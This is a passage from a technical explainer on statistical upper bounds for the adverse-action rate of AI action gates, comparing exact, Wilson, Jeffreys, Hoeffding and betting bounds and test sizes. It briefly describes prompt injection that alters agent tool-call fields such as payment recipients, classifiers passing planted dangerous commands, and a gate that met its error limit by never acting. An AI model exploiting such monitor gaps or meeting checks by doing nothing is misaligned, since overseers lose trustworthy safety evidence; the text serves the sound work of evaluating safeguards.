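The code treats k = n separately because the Beta distribution is undefined when a parameter is zero. If every authorized action was adverse, no rate is too high to fit the result, so U is 1. The same line covers a gate that authorized nothing, since n = 0 gives no evidence about authorized actions and U is again 1. A careless script might instead divide zero by zero, or report "no adverse actions" for a gate that refused everything. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* has a similar rule for its clinical decisions, under which a check cannot pass if the set of cases it needs is empty.

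The function accepts any pair of counts, so the tester has to supply the right ones. Jawad and colleagues use the same Beta formula for their guardrail prompts. They bound a false-acceptance rate, so k is the number of missed attacks and n is the total number of attacks. For the adverse-action rate, n has to be the number of authorized actions.

### Why the true rate rarely exceeds U

The proof of the guarantee needs only the fact that the probability of k or fewer adverse actions falls as p rises. This holds because, with the random numbers above held fixed, raising p can only turn harmless actions into adverse ones.

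Let p be the true rate. U is the largest rate at which the probability of k or fewer adverse actions is at least δ, so if U is below p, that probability is less than δ at rate p. This is true only of the lowest counts, up to some count c. The bound therefore fails exactly when the test finds c or fewer adverse actions, and by the choice of c this happens with probability less than δ. If the probability of zero adverse actions at rate p is δ or more, no count gives a U below p and the bound cannot fail. This holds for every n, so it also holds when n varies with the gate's decisions.

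For a gate with a true rate of 1% and 600 authorized actions, the table shows that U is below the true rate only when the test finds zero or one adverse action. The bound therefore fails 1.7% of the time, well under the permitted 5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the failure probability usually can't be exactly 5%. It comes close only when the true rate is just above a value U can take, such as 0.498%. If the true rate is 0.4%, the bound can never fail, because 0.498% is the lowest U that 600 actions can produce.

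The exact bound's actual coverage is therefore often higher than its stated confidence level. Scholz, who writes about accidents and rare defects, regards the extra coverage as a bonus. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never drops below the stated level, but it also measures how much wider this makes them. Approximate formulas give narrower intervals by giving up some of that guarantee. In machine learning, the exact bound on held-out data is called the "test set bound". Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, wanted researchers to start routinely reporting it for classifiers.

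### One-sided and two-sided limits

Many statistical tools return a two-sided 95% interval by default. The upper end of that interval, used alone in a safety claim, is a 97.5% upper bound rather than a 95% one, because its error level is δ/2 = 0.025.

| Adverse actions out of 600 | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 0.79% | 0.93% |
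| 3 | 1.29% | 1.45% |

Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, attribute the extra length of the standard Clopper–Pearson interval at zero failures to the equation for the lower limit. That equation has no solution when there are no failures, so the limit is zero. Their interest came from a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no joint at the site had ever failed.

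This mistake errs towards caution, so the claim stays true, but it can fail a gate that should pass. To show a rate of at most 0.5% with zero failures, a tester needs 598 authorized actions with the one-sided bound and 736 with the upper end of the two-sided interval. The mistake also makes comparisons misleading, since two gates with identical results look different if one developer reports 0.50% and the other 0.61%. Besanson prints both kinds of limit in neighbouring columns of one table, two-sided for the observed rates and one-sided for the bounds estimated beforehand, so readers have to check which kind each column uses.

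If a tool offers only two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, the upper end of the 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound, because the remaining 10% is split equally between the two ends.

### How large the test split has to be

The zero-failure formula also works backwards. If the tester wants U to be no higher than the tolerance α and expects no adverse actions, the number of authorized actions has to be at least

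n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α), rounded up

At 95% confidence, a test split with no adverse actions must contain at least 59 authorized actions to bound the rate at 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Making the tolerance ten times stricter takes about ten times as many actions. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the requirement by only about half, from 598 to 919 actions for a tolerance of 0.5%.

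These numbers are minimums, and they are enough only if no failures occur. Scholz describes the method as running the trials and hoping for the best. A good but imperfect gate will often fail the test. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5% and the gate's true adverse-action rate is 0.1%. The chance of seeing no adverse actions among 598 authorized actions is only 55%, so the gate would fail about 45% of the time even though its true rate is a fifth of the tolerance.

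A larger test that allows a few failures is better. The table gives the smallest number of authorized actions needed for each number of failures allowed, at a tolerance of 0.5% and 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Authorized actions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% | 44% |
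| 2 | 1,258 | 87% | 54% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 93% | 63% |

In every row, a gate whose true rate is above 0.5% passes at most 5% of the time. A larger test only makes a good gate less likely to fail by chance. A developer who thinks the gate's rate is close to 0.2% should probably skip the smallest test, because the gate would fail it 70% of the time and the attempt would use up the test split.

The tester has to pick a row before the run. Starting with 598 actions and, if one turns out adverse, continuing to 947 under the rule that allows one gives a bad gate two chances to pass. A gate with a true adverse-action rate of exactly 0.5% passes the first stage 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it has one failure in the first stage and none in the next 349 actions. In total, it passes 7.6% of the time instead of the claimed 5%.

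These numbers count authorized actions, but the tester collects proposals. The number of proposals needed is roughly the number of authorized actions divided by the share of proposals the gate is likely to authorize, which the tester can estimate from the calibration split. Our example gate authorizes 60%, so 598 authorized actions take about 997 proposals, and 947 take about 1,579. A stricter gate takes more proposals to certify this way, even if it is very safe. One that authorizes 10% of proposals would need about 5,980 to reach 598 authorized actions.

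Dividing gives only the average, and with 997 proposals the gate has roughly an even chance of authorizing fewer than 598. About 1,040 proposals make it 95% likely that the gate authorizes enough. Alternatively, the tester can draw proposals until the gate has authorized exactly 598. The tester normally has to fix the number of trials in advance, but this method is safe because the stopping point depends only on the gate's decisions, not on which actions were adverse. It is not safe if anyone looks at the labels before the drawing ends.

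The bound needs labels only for the authorized actions, which can save a lot of work when the gate is strict. But labellers who see only these actions know what the gate decided in every case, so it is worth mixing in some refused proposals.

### When several bounds add up

A test with no failures affects the final figure more when a tester bounds each part of a gate separately and adds the results. In one of Besanson's experiments, the model had to read from each document whether it shows an approval and where the data are stored. The test used 150 held-out records for each field. With no misreadings in 150 records, the one-sided 95% bound for one field is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or 0.0198.

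If the model reads every field correctly, the fixed rule gives the right verdict. A "deny" can therefore become an "allow" only if the model misreads at least one field, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the fields' error rates. Adding the two bounds gives 0.0395. To cover changes in either direction, Besanson must also add a bound for each field on how often the model's answer is too uncertain to use, which brings the total to 0.0791. Besanson calls these figures "the floor" because they are for a model that made no error of any kind, and no result on 150 records could have given lower ones.

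The floor was far above the highest rate of unsafe changes observed in any test condition, which was 1 in 700, or 0.0014. Besanson reports as a result that no condition exceeded its bound, but concedes that this was easy to achieve. Even in the conditions with the lowest bound, the gate could have made 27 unsafe changes without exceeding it.

Adding the bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%, because each of the two has a 5% chance of being too low. To keep 95% for both together, each field has to use an error level of 2.5%, which raises the floor from 0.0395 to 0.0486. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a similar objection to the rule of three, that combining several of its limits gives a more pessimistic result than anyone chose.

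Testing more records per field would lower the floor, but slowly. Getting the two-field floor down to 0.5% would take 1,197 error-free records per field, even without restoring joint 95% confidence. Counting the gate's final decisions is usually better because it gives one bound instead of a sum. For the conditions without an unsafe change, this direct bound is 0.0043, about a ninth of the current two-field floor. Adding the field bounds makes more sense when many rules use the same readings and testing each rule separately is impractical.

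## Choosing a different formula for the bound

Researchers compute upper bounds with many formulas besides the exact one, and for the same test the results can differ more than tenfold. Here are six of them, applied to 600 authorized actions at 95% confidence:

| Formula | 0 adverse | 1 adverse | 3 adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.44% | 0.97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.32% | 0.65% | 1.17% |
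| Wilson | 0.45% | 0.74% | 1.24% |
| Exact | 0.50% | 0.79% | 1.29% |
| Chernoff–KL | 0.50% | 0.95% | 1.56% |
| Hoeffding | 5.00% | 5.16% | 5.50% |

The last three formulas in the table give a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The first three can do so more often, which matters because a developer who wants a low number is likely to choose one of them.

### Three approximate formulas

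The normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval, treats the count of adverse actions as if it followed a bell curve. Write p̂ for the observed rate k/n, and z for 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 95% of the time. The bound is

U = p̂ + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate varies from test to test. If a test has no adverse actions, the estimate is zero and so is the bound, even if the test has only one action. A bound of zero would mean that the gate never authorizes an adverse action.

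A larger test doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% normal interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 trials, the upper end of the interval after one failure falls just below 0.5%. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever a test has exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of tests.

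Wilson's formula, from 1927, also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the variation from the candidate rate p instead of the observed one. U is the rate p at which p − p̂ = z · √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives

U = [p̂ + z²/2n + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With no adverse actions, this bound reduces to z²/(n + z²), or 0.45% in the example. That is still slightly too low, because a bell curve fits poorly when the expected count is only two or three. At a true rate of 0.45%, the curve underestimates the chance of seeing no adverse actions in the test.

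The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution for the true rate, Beta(½, ½), and updates it with the test results. U is the value that the updated distribution puts 95% of its probability below:

U = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + ½, n − k + ½)

This looks almost the same as the exact formula, whose parameters are k + 1 and n − k. The difference of one half hardly matters when there are plenty of failures, but it lowers the bound by about a third when there are none. With no failures, the bound also depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would give 0.497% instead of 0.32%.

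### How often a low bound is wrong

If the gate's true adverse-action rate is 0.33%, the chance of a clean test, with no adverse actions among 600, is 0.9967^600, or 13.8%. The Jeffreys bound after a clean test is 0.32%, which is below the true rate, so a bound that should fail at most 5% of the time fails 13.8% of the time for this gate. Wilson's formula does better, but at a true rate of 0.46%, its clean-test bound of 0.45% is too low, and 6.3% of tests are clean. The normal approximation fails whenever the test is clean, which happens 55% of the time at a true rate of 0.1%.

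This argument also shows that, among formulas whose bound never falls as the number of adverse actions rises, the exact formula gives the lowest bound for every count that keeps the promised error level. If another such formula gave a lower bound for some count k, some true rates would lie between the two bounds. At any of those rates, the chance of k or fewer adverse actions is greater than δ, and every such result gives a bound below the true rate, so the formula's chance of error exceeds δ.

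Brown and colleagues cite two exact methods that they say are better, but both are for two-sided intervals. Such intervals can shift error from one end to the other, which an upper bound can't do because it has only one end.

### The case for being right on average

The exact bound's guarantee makes it conservative, so it usually fails less often than the error level allows. Brown and colleagues call the two-sided exact interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists that coverage never drop below the stated level. They prefer coverage that is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below, but close to it on average.

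Choosing a different formula can greatly reduce the number of authorized actions a tester needs. To show a rate of at most 0.5% with no failures, a tester needs 598 actions with the exact bound, 539 with Wilson's and about 383 with Jeffreys. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* derives general expressions for the extra sample size the exact bound requires.

Brown and colleagues average over all true rates from 0 to 1, so the rates that matter for a gate, those below 1%, get only a hundredth of the weight. The Jeffreys bound would fail in exactly 5% of tests overall if true rates followed its prior. But that prior puts half its probability on adverse-action rates above 50% and only about 6% on rates below 1%, which probably doesn't describe any real population of gates.

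A formula that gives good two-sided intervals can still give poor one-sided bounds, because low coverage at one end can be offset by high coverage at the other. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, therefore compared ten formulas for one-sided use with samples of 30. Their plots are for lower bounds on high rates, which mirror upper bounds on low rates. The exact bound's coverage never fell below 95%, while the Jeffreys bound's coverage had deep dips near both ends of the range.

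For very low rates, Kott and Liu prefer three other methods, including one they designed to correct for the lopsided distribution of the count. On our clean test, that formula gives a bound of 0.36%. If the true rate is just above that, the bound falls below it about 12% of the time. Another is the "mid-P" bound, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, but their comparison replaces it with the exact bound when there are no failures. Brown and colleagues also criticize the exact method, but they consider the Jeffreys interval's upper limit at zero failures too small and replace it with the exact limit.

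Average coverage makes more sense for someone who computes hundreds of bounds. Liu and Kott give the example of the US tax authority, which reviews the accuracy of its customer service every month at many locations. If the bounds hold about 95% of the time overall, a few that fail more often do little harm. A developer who certifies one gate has no other bounds to average over.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff–KL

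The Hoeffding bound errs in the other direction. It adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

U = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 600 actions at 95% confidence, the margin is 5.0 percentage points, however many actions turn out adverse. It has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%, where counts vary most, so it is far too wide for rare events. It also shrinks slowly, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. Bounding the rate at 0.5% with no adverse actions takes 59,915 authorized actions, about a hundred times as many as the exact bound needs.

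The Chernoff–KL bound adapts to the observed rate. It starts from Chernoff's inequality, which says that at a true rate p the chance of k or fewer adverse actions is at most e^(−n · kl(p̂‖p)) when p is above p̂. Here kl measures how far apart two rates are:

kl(p̂‖p) = p̂ · ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))

U is the largest p at which n · kl(p̂‖p) is at most ln(1/δ). With no adverse actions, kl is −ln(1 − p), so U is 1 − δ^(1/n), which equals the exact bound. With one or more adverse actions, U is higher than the exact bound.

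Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses this bound to decide which payments a bank may approve without human review. In one example, auditors had found 85 frauds among 6,643 transactions with low risk scores, an observed rate of 1.28%. The bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the rule allowed automatic approval. The error level was only about 0.0004 because the method divides a total error level of 5% among many thresholds and dates. The exact binomial bound at that level would be slightly lower, about 1.8%, but it assumes a constant chance of fraud. Deng's bound still holds if that chance changes from one audit to the next, even in response to earlier results.

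For independent yes-or-no labels, the exact bound is never higher than Chernoff–KL, which is never higher than Hoeffding. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured the practical effect of choosing between the Hoeffding and exact bounds. Their gate returns a language model's answer if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer. For each bound, they looked for the highest threshold that kept the upper bound on the error rate among returned answers within the tolerance, and they repeated this on 100 random splits of the data for each of seven models.

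At a tolerance of 5% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, and it failed in 52 splits for the seventh. The exact bound failed in 99 splits for one model, at most 34 for two others, and none for the remaining four. At a tolerance of 10%, both bounds always gave a threshold, but the exact bound let the gate answer more questions, raising the share from 38% to 52% for the smallest model. At 20%, the bounds gave identical results because every model's error rate was below the tolerance even without a gate.

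With yes-or-no labels, the exact bound is never higher than Hoeffding's, however many answers pass the gate, so there is no statistical reason to choose Hoeffding. Dong and Shinnou describe the exact bound only as often the less conservative of the two when few answers pass. Their experiments do not show that the certified thresholds are valid, because they don't apply the stricter error level that the paper's theorem requires for trying many thresholds on the same data. For one model on a second dataset, the exact bound certified a threshold in only 14 splits, and in those the average error rate on the test data was 5.5%, above the tolerance.

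### Severity scores

The binomial formula needs a count of adverse actions, so it doesn't directly apply if labellers give each action a severity between 0 and 1. The quantity to bound is then the average severity per authorized action.

CASEL, the system with six possible outcomes for each proposed action, defines its loss as c · F, where F is 1 if the action is invalid and 0 otherwise, and c is the consequence of getting it wrong. Zhang and colleagues calculate c by multiplying a base severity for each tool by a factor for the scope of the action, such as the amount of money or the number of records, and capping the result at 1. They fix the base severity in advance from properties such as write access and the sensitivity of the data. In their simulation, c is mostly 0.02 to 0.20 for actions that only read data and 0.55 to 1 for irreversible ones.

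A bound on the average of a severity-weighted loss doesn't show how often actions go wrong. An average loss of 0.005 could mean that 0.5% of actions are disasters or that 5% are minor nuisances. Anyone who cares about the difference should also bound the rate of severe actions separately, using a simple count of them.

Zhang and colleagues use the Hoeffding bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. They tested it with 40,000 simulated records, taking only one action from each run to keep the records independent. Without any threshold, the gate executed 69% of the actions directly, and the true average loss of those actions was 0.0048. The rule could certify them only for tolerances of 0.015 or more, because the Hoeffding margin was about 0.010. With 160,000 records, the strictest tolerance the rule could certify in every simulation fell to 0.009.

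The empirical Bernstein bound is usually better when most losses are zero, because its margin depends on how much the losses vary. Zhang and Kang give it as

U = m̂ + √(2s² · ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 · ln(3/δ)/n

where m̂ is the average observed loss and s² is the sample variance. A loss between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.0048 has a variance of at most 0.0048. If the observed average was close to the true one, this formula would have given Zhang and colleagues a margin of at most about 0.0022 on their original 40,000 records, even after allowing for their 20 candidate thresholds.

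Zhang and Kang report that switching from Hoeffding to empirical Bernstein lowered the bound for their coding agent from 17.1% to 15.7%. But with their 1,200 programs and an observed rate of 14.2%, both of their formulas give 18.1%. Their labels are yes-or-no, so they could have used the exact bound, which is about 16%.

A betting bound tests each candidate average m by betting against it. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, for each action with loss X, multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(m − X), where λ is a number fixed before the test. The wealth therefore grows when the loss is below m and shrinks when it is above. If the true average is m or higher, the bet does not favour the tester, so the chance that the wealth reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester rejects m if the wealth reaches 20, and U is the lowest m rejected. For other error levels δ, the threshold is 1/δ.

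Suppose that in our example 594 of the 600 authorized actions have a severity of 0. Five have a severity of 0.1, because each overwrote a file that the user could easily restore. One has a severity of 0.5, because it sent an email to the wrong colleague. The severities add up to 1, so the average is 1/600, or about 0.0017.

| Method | 95% upper bound on the average loss |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0516 |
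| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0247 |
| Exact bound, counting all six as fully adverse | 0.0196 |
| Betting, with λ = 0.5 | 0.0118 |

The bound in the third row is valid because no loss is greater than 1, so the average loss can't exceed the rate of actions with any loss. It is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound here because the last term of the Bernstein formula alone is 0.0205. That term shrinks quickly as the test grows. With 60,000 actions in the same proportions, the empirical Bernstein bound would be 0.0021, and the bound from the count would be 0.0107.

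The betting bound is the lowest of the four, but it depends on λ. With no losses, λ = 0.5 gives 0.0100, twice the exact bound. The largest possible stake, λ = 1/(1 − m), would reproduce the exact bound when there are no losses, but a single loss of 1 would wipe out the whole stake. A tester who tries several values of λ after seeing the losses and reports the lowest bound no longer has a 95% guarantee. Some betting methods adjust λ during the test, using only earlier actions, and these can also stay valid when the tester checks the data repeatedly.

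### A fixed list of actions

The binomial formula treats the tested actions as a sample from an endless stream, but sometimes the question is about a finite list. Suppose a gate has authorized 1,000 queued database changes, and a reviewer checks a random 600 of them before any of them run. As Liu and Kott note, the number of adverse actions in such a sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, because the reviewer never draws the same change twice.

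Let N be the length of the list and A the unknown number of adverse actions on it. The chance of finding k or fewer in a sample of n is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(A, i) · C(N − A, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from 0 to k

The upper bound on A is the largest whole number for which this chance is at least δ. If the list contained three adverse changes, the reviewer would have a 6.4% chance of finding none in the sample. With four, the chance would be 2.5%. So if the reviewer finds none, we can say with 95% confidence that the list contains at most three, or 0.3%, compared with 0.50% from the binomial formula. Any adverse changes would be among the 400 unchecked ones, so the upper bound for those is 0.75%.

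For a list of 100,000 the bound would be 0.496%, so the correction only matters when the sample is a sizeable part of the list. The corrected bound also applies only to actions on the list. For actions the gate will authorize next month, the binomial formula is the right one, even if the reviewer has checked every item on the list.

### Which formula to use

For yes-or-no labels, the exact bound suits independent actions, and the hypergeometric bound suits a claim about only a fixed list. For severity scores, a betting bound with λ fixed in advance is the better choice, or empirical Bernstein if the test is large and a simple formula is preferable. Hoeffding is a last resort when rates are small. The plan should name the formula for the same reason that it fixes the tolerance.

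## How the bound relates to the observed false-acceptance rate

Because the three rates share a numerator but not a denominator, one test gives three bounds. For the example gate, which authorized no adverse proposal, the exact 95% bounds are:

| Rate | Trials | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse-action rate | 600 authorized actions | 0% | 0.50% |
| False-acceptance rate | 150 adverse proposals | 0% | 1.98% |
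| Joint rate | 1,000 proposals | 0% | 0.30% |

An observed false-acceptance rate of zero therefore doesn't show that any of the three true rates is zero. The gate could miss nearly one adverse proposal in 50 and still have a 5% chance of producing this result.

The three bounds are consistent, because each one multiplied by its number of trials corresponds to an average of about three adverse authorized actions in a test of this size. The joint rate always has the lowest bound because it has the most trials. Presenting its 0.30% as a bound on the false-acceptance rate would understate that rate's bound by a factor of more than six. For a stricter gate that authorized only 100 of the 1,000 proposals, the bound on the adverse-action rate would be 2.95%, about ten times the joint bound.

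Bounding the false-acceptance rate also takes more labelling, because the tester has to find the adverse proposals among the refused ones as well. There have to be enough adverse proposals to give a useful bound. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals had been adverse and none of them had been accepted, the upper bound on the false-acceptance rate would still be 25.9%.

A small experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the same effect in a test with failures. Their inspection robot sometimes has to turn a part to expose another face, and a gate checks camera images to confirm that the right face is showing before the robot measures it. In 40 runs, the robot exposed the wrong face 25 times. The gate admitted 2 of those 25 wrong faces and 14 of the 15 correct ones. The false-acceptance rate is therefore 2 out of 25, or 8%, the adverse-action rate is 2 out of the 16 admitted faces, or 12.5%, and the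 joint rate is 2 out of all 40 runs, or 5%. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bounds would be 23%, 34% and 15%, respectively. The adverse-action rate has the highest bound here because the gate admitted fewer faces than there were wrong ones.

### Converting one rate into another

Developers often publish a false-acceptance rate when the user needs an adverse-action rate. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers. Write π for the share of proposals that are adverse, f for the false-acceptance rate, and h for the share of harmless proposals that the gate authorizes. Out of N proposals, the gate on average authorizes πfN adverse ones and (1 − π)hN harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the total gives Bayes' rule:

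adverse-action rate = πf / (πf + (1 − π)h)

The numerator, πf, is the joint rate.

In the example, π is 15% and h is 600/850, or 70.6%. If the false-acceptance rate equals its bound of 1.98%, the adverse-action rate is 0.49%, close to the direct bound of 0.50%. If a second customer uses the same gate with f and h unchanged, but half of that customer's proposals are adverse, the adverse-action rate rises to 2.7%.

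| Share of proposals that are adverse | False-acceptance rate | Joint rate | Adverse-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 1.98% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 15% | 1.98% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 1.98% | 0.99% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 1.98% | 1.8% | 20% |

The gate multiplies the odds, meaning the number of adverse actions per harmless one, by f/h, which is 0.028 here. If adverse and harmless proposals are equally common, the gate authorizes 28 adverse actions for every 1,000 harmless ones. The gate reduces the odds by the same factor for every customer, so customers with higher odds before the gate still have higher odds after it.

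If only the mix of adverse and harmless proposals changes, the false-acceptance rate and the acceptance rate of harmless proposals carry over to deployment, but the adverse-action rate and the joint rate do not. This assumes that both adverse and harmless proposals are as hard to recognize in deployment as in the test. This assumption may fail if attackers adapt to the gate.

For example, if better gripping reduced the wrong faces from 25 in 40 runs to 5 in 40, the adverse-action rate of the robot's gate would fall from 12.5% to about 1.2%, even though the gate would be no better at recognizing a wrong face.

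The adverse-action rate can also be low when the false-acceptance rate is high. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of the planted dangerous commands. If one real command in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier authorized nearly all the harmless ones, about 0.011% of authorized commands would be dangerous. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those commands can do.

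Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, deal with the same problem in the tool calls of AI agents. Text hidden in an email or web page may change one field of a call, such as the account that receives a payment, so their gate checks each field separately. They call a field violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. For each type of field, they limit the joint rate, which is the share of all fields of that type that are both violated and allowed. They also report the same count as a share of attacked fields, which is close to a false-acceptance rate, although the denominator includes attacks that failed to change the field. Only attacked fields can be violated, so the first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of fields under attack.

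In the test data, 85% to 94% of the fields that determine where an action goes were under attack, so the joint rate and the false-acceptance rate are nearly equal. With GPT-4o as the agent, a gate calibrated on whole tool calls had a joint rate of 5.0% and a false-acceptance rate of 5.5%. If only 1% of such fields were under attack, the joint rate would fall to about 0.05%, and the gate would easily meet a 1% limit while still letting through 5.5% of attacked fields. If a company tested the gate in a month with that 1% share, the joint rate it measured would rise roughly twentyfold if the share later reached 20%.

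Averaging over different types of field can hide even more. In another of their tests, the gate for whole calls allowed every attacked destination field, yet its violation rate across all fields was 2.9%, well within its 10% limit, because the harmless fields kept the average low.

### Dividing the error level

The conversion gave 2.7% for the customer whose proposals are half adverse, but this is not a 95% upper bound. It uses an upper bound for f and treats h as known, although h is also estimated from the test. A valid bound must account for the uncertainty in both.

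As with Besanson's field bounds, the two estimates have to share the error level δ. Giving each 2.5% raises the upper bound on f from 1.98% to 2.43%. For h, the tester needs a lower bound, which is about 67%, because authorizing fewer harmless proposals raises the adverse share of authorized actions. With both bounds in the formula, the adverse-action rate is at most 3.5% with 95% confidence, provided that half of the proposals really are adverse.

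The error level can be divided unequally between f and h. The test has 850 harmless proposals and only 150 adverse ones, so it estimates h more precisely, and it makes sense to give h the smaller share. With 4.5% for f and 0.5% for h, the bound falls to about 3.0%. The tester has to choose the division before seeing the results or use separate data to choose it.

Rahman and colleagues tried the second approach. They computed an exact bound for each group of fields and needed all the bounds to hold at once, so they divided δ among the groups. Using separate data to choose the division allowed no more useful work than dividing δ equally, and they recommend the equal division.

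If the adverse share is also an estimate, it must be given part of the error level too. In the original example, composing the bound from f, h and the adverse share, with a third of the 5% for each, would give about 0.85%. Counting adverse actions among the 600 authorized ones gives a bound of 0.50%. Composing a bound therefore makes sense only when the direct count is unavailable, usually because the deployment has a different mix from the test.

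### Low bounds for gates that do almost nothing

A large enough test can make the bounds on the false-acceptance rate and the joint rate arbitrarily low for a gate that refuses every proposal. A limit on either rate alone therefore can't distinguish this gate from one that is good at recognizing danger.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* began with a case of this kind. Its system matches network intrusion alerts to known attack techniques and hands an alert to a human analyst when its confidence is low. In one training run, a conventional classifier met its limit on wrong automatic matches by never making an automatic match. Retraining with 20 random seeds didn't reproduce the failure, so it may have been due to chance. But a classifier that makes no automatic matches will always meet the limit.

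The cancer-drug part of *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* has a better documented example, a rule that made no unnecessary activations across 244 families of cancer cell lines because it never activated. Activating the rule for a family corresponds to authorizing an action, and activating it where there is nothing to gain corresponds to an adverse action.

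The test also included seven families with a clear gain available. The rule missed all seven, so its gain was zero. The 99.5% upper bound on its false-activation rate was 0.02148, but the test had no trials for the equivalent of the adverse-action rate, so the upper bound on that rate is 100%.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because all seven families with a clear gain had a score of zero. A rule that activated the nine families with nonzero scores would have been wrong every time, since none of them had anything to gain. Its observed false-activation rate would still have been only 9 out of 244, or 3.7%, because most families would not have been activated.

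A less extreme case in the same study involves microscope images of cells treated with chemical compounds. The rule chose 595 of 11,265 compounds for extra imaging. Extra imaging counted as unnecessary for 4,453 of the compounds, including 206 of those chosen. The false-activation rate was therefore 4.6%, with a 95% bound of 5.2%, below the limit of 7.5%. But the 206 made up 34.6% of the chosen compounds, with a bound of 38.0%, above the limit of 35%. The researchers kept the fixed plan.

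The rule's ability to tell which compounds need extra imaging contributes little to its low false-activation rate. It chose 4.6% of the compounds that didn't need extra imaging and 5.7% of the rest, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Choosing 595 compounds at random would give a false-activation rate of about 5.3%, and would almost certainly have met the 7.5% limit too. The limit on the share of chosen compounds that didn't need extra imaging revealed this problem.

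A rule can also be useful without any observed false activations. In the study's simulation, the rule activated in none of the 400 cases with nothing to gain and in 342 of the 500 cases with a gain. The 99.5% bound on the false-activation rate was 1.3%. With the 342 activations as the denominator, the bound is 1.5%, but that figure applies only to the mix of cases the researchers constructed.

The adverse-action rate alone does not show how well a gate detects adverse proposals. A gate that authorizes everything has an adverse-action rate equal to the share of adverse proposals. If such a gate is tested on 1,000 proposals, one of which is adverse, the 95% upper bound is 0.47%. That is lower than the 0.50% bound for the example gate, which caught all 150 adverse proposals it received. Both bounds are correct, and a user who cares only about the actions that run may be content with either gate.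 But the first gate blocks nothing, so its adverse-action rate will rise whenever the share of adverse proposals rises. A developer who wants to show that the gate itself works should also report the false-acceptance rate.

### Adding a minimum action rate

A limit on the joint rate becomes more informative together with a minimum action rate, the share of all proposals that the gate authorizes. The joint rate equals the action rate multiplied by the adverse-action rate. Suppose the joint rate is at most α and the action rate is at least ρ. (Here α limits the joint rate, whereas elsewhere it is the tolerance for the adverse-action rate.) Then

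adverse-action rate ≤ α/ρ

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification* proves this and gives the example of α = 5% and ρ = 80%, meaning that at most 5% of all cases get a wrong automatic decision and at least 80% get an automatic decision. At most 6.25% of automatic decisions are therefore wrong, and at least 75% of all cases get a correct one. Without a minimum action rate, a system that acts in only 5% of cases could be wrong every time and still meet the 5% limit.

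The result is useful when a developer publishes only a joint guarantee, as Feng and colleagues do for their phone agent. With a joint limit of 1%, an agent that executes at least half of the proposed actions has an adverse-action rate of at most 2%. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would have to halve the joint limit. Feng and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average, so the limit on the adverse-action rate does too.

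The minimum action rate needs its own evidence, so the paper uses Hoeffding's formula to compute a lower confidence bound on it from a separate sample. It warns against treating the observed share as a guarantee. The paper doesn't give one confidence level for the whole claim because its joint limit is guaranteed only on average, while its action-rate bound holds at a confidence level.

A held-out test can give confidence bounds on both the joint rate and the action rate. In our example, allowing 2.5% error for each bound gives a joint rate of at most 0.37% and an action rate of at least 55.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.66%, again higher than the 0.50% from a direct count.

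Dividing by a minimum share also bounds the rate within part of a stream. Rahman and colleagues point out that if one type makes up about 12% of all fields, a limit of 1% on the overall violation rate still allows violations in about 8% of the fields of that type. Similarly, a company with a single limit for all its agent's actions could have a much higher joint rate among payments if payments are rare.

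### Two meanings of "false accept"

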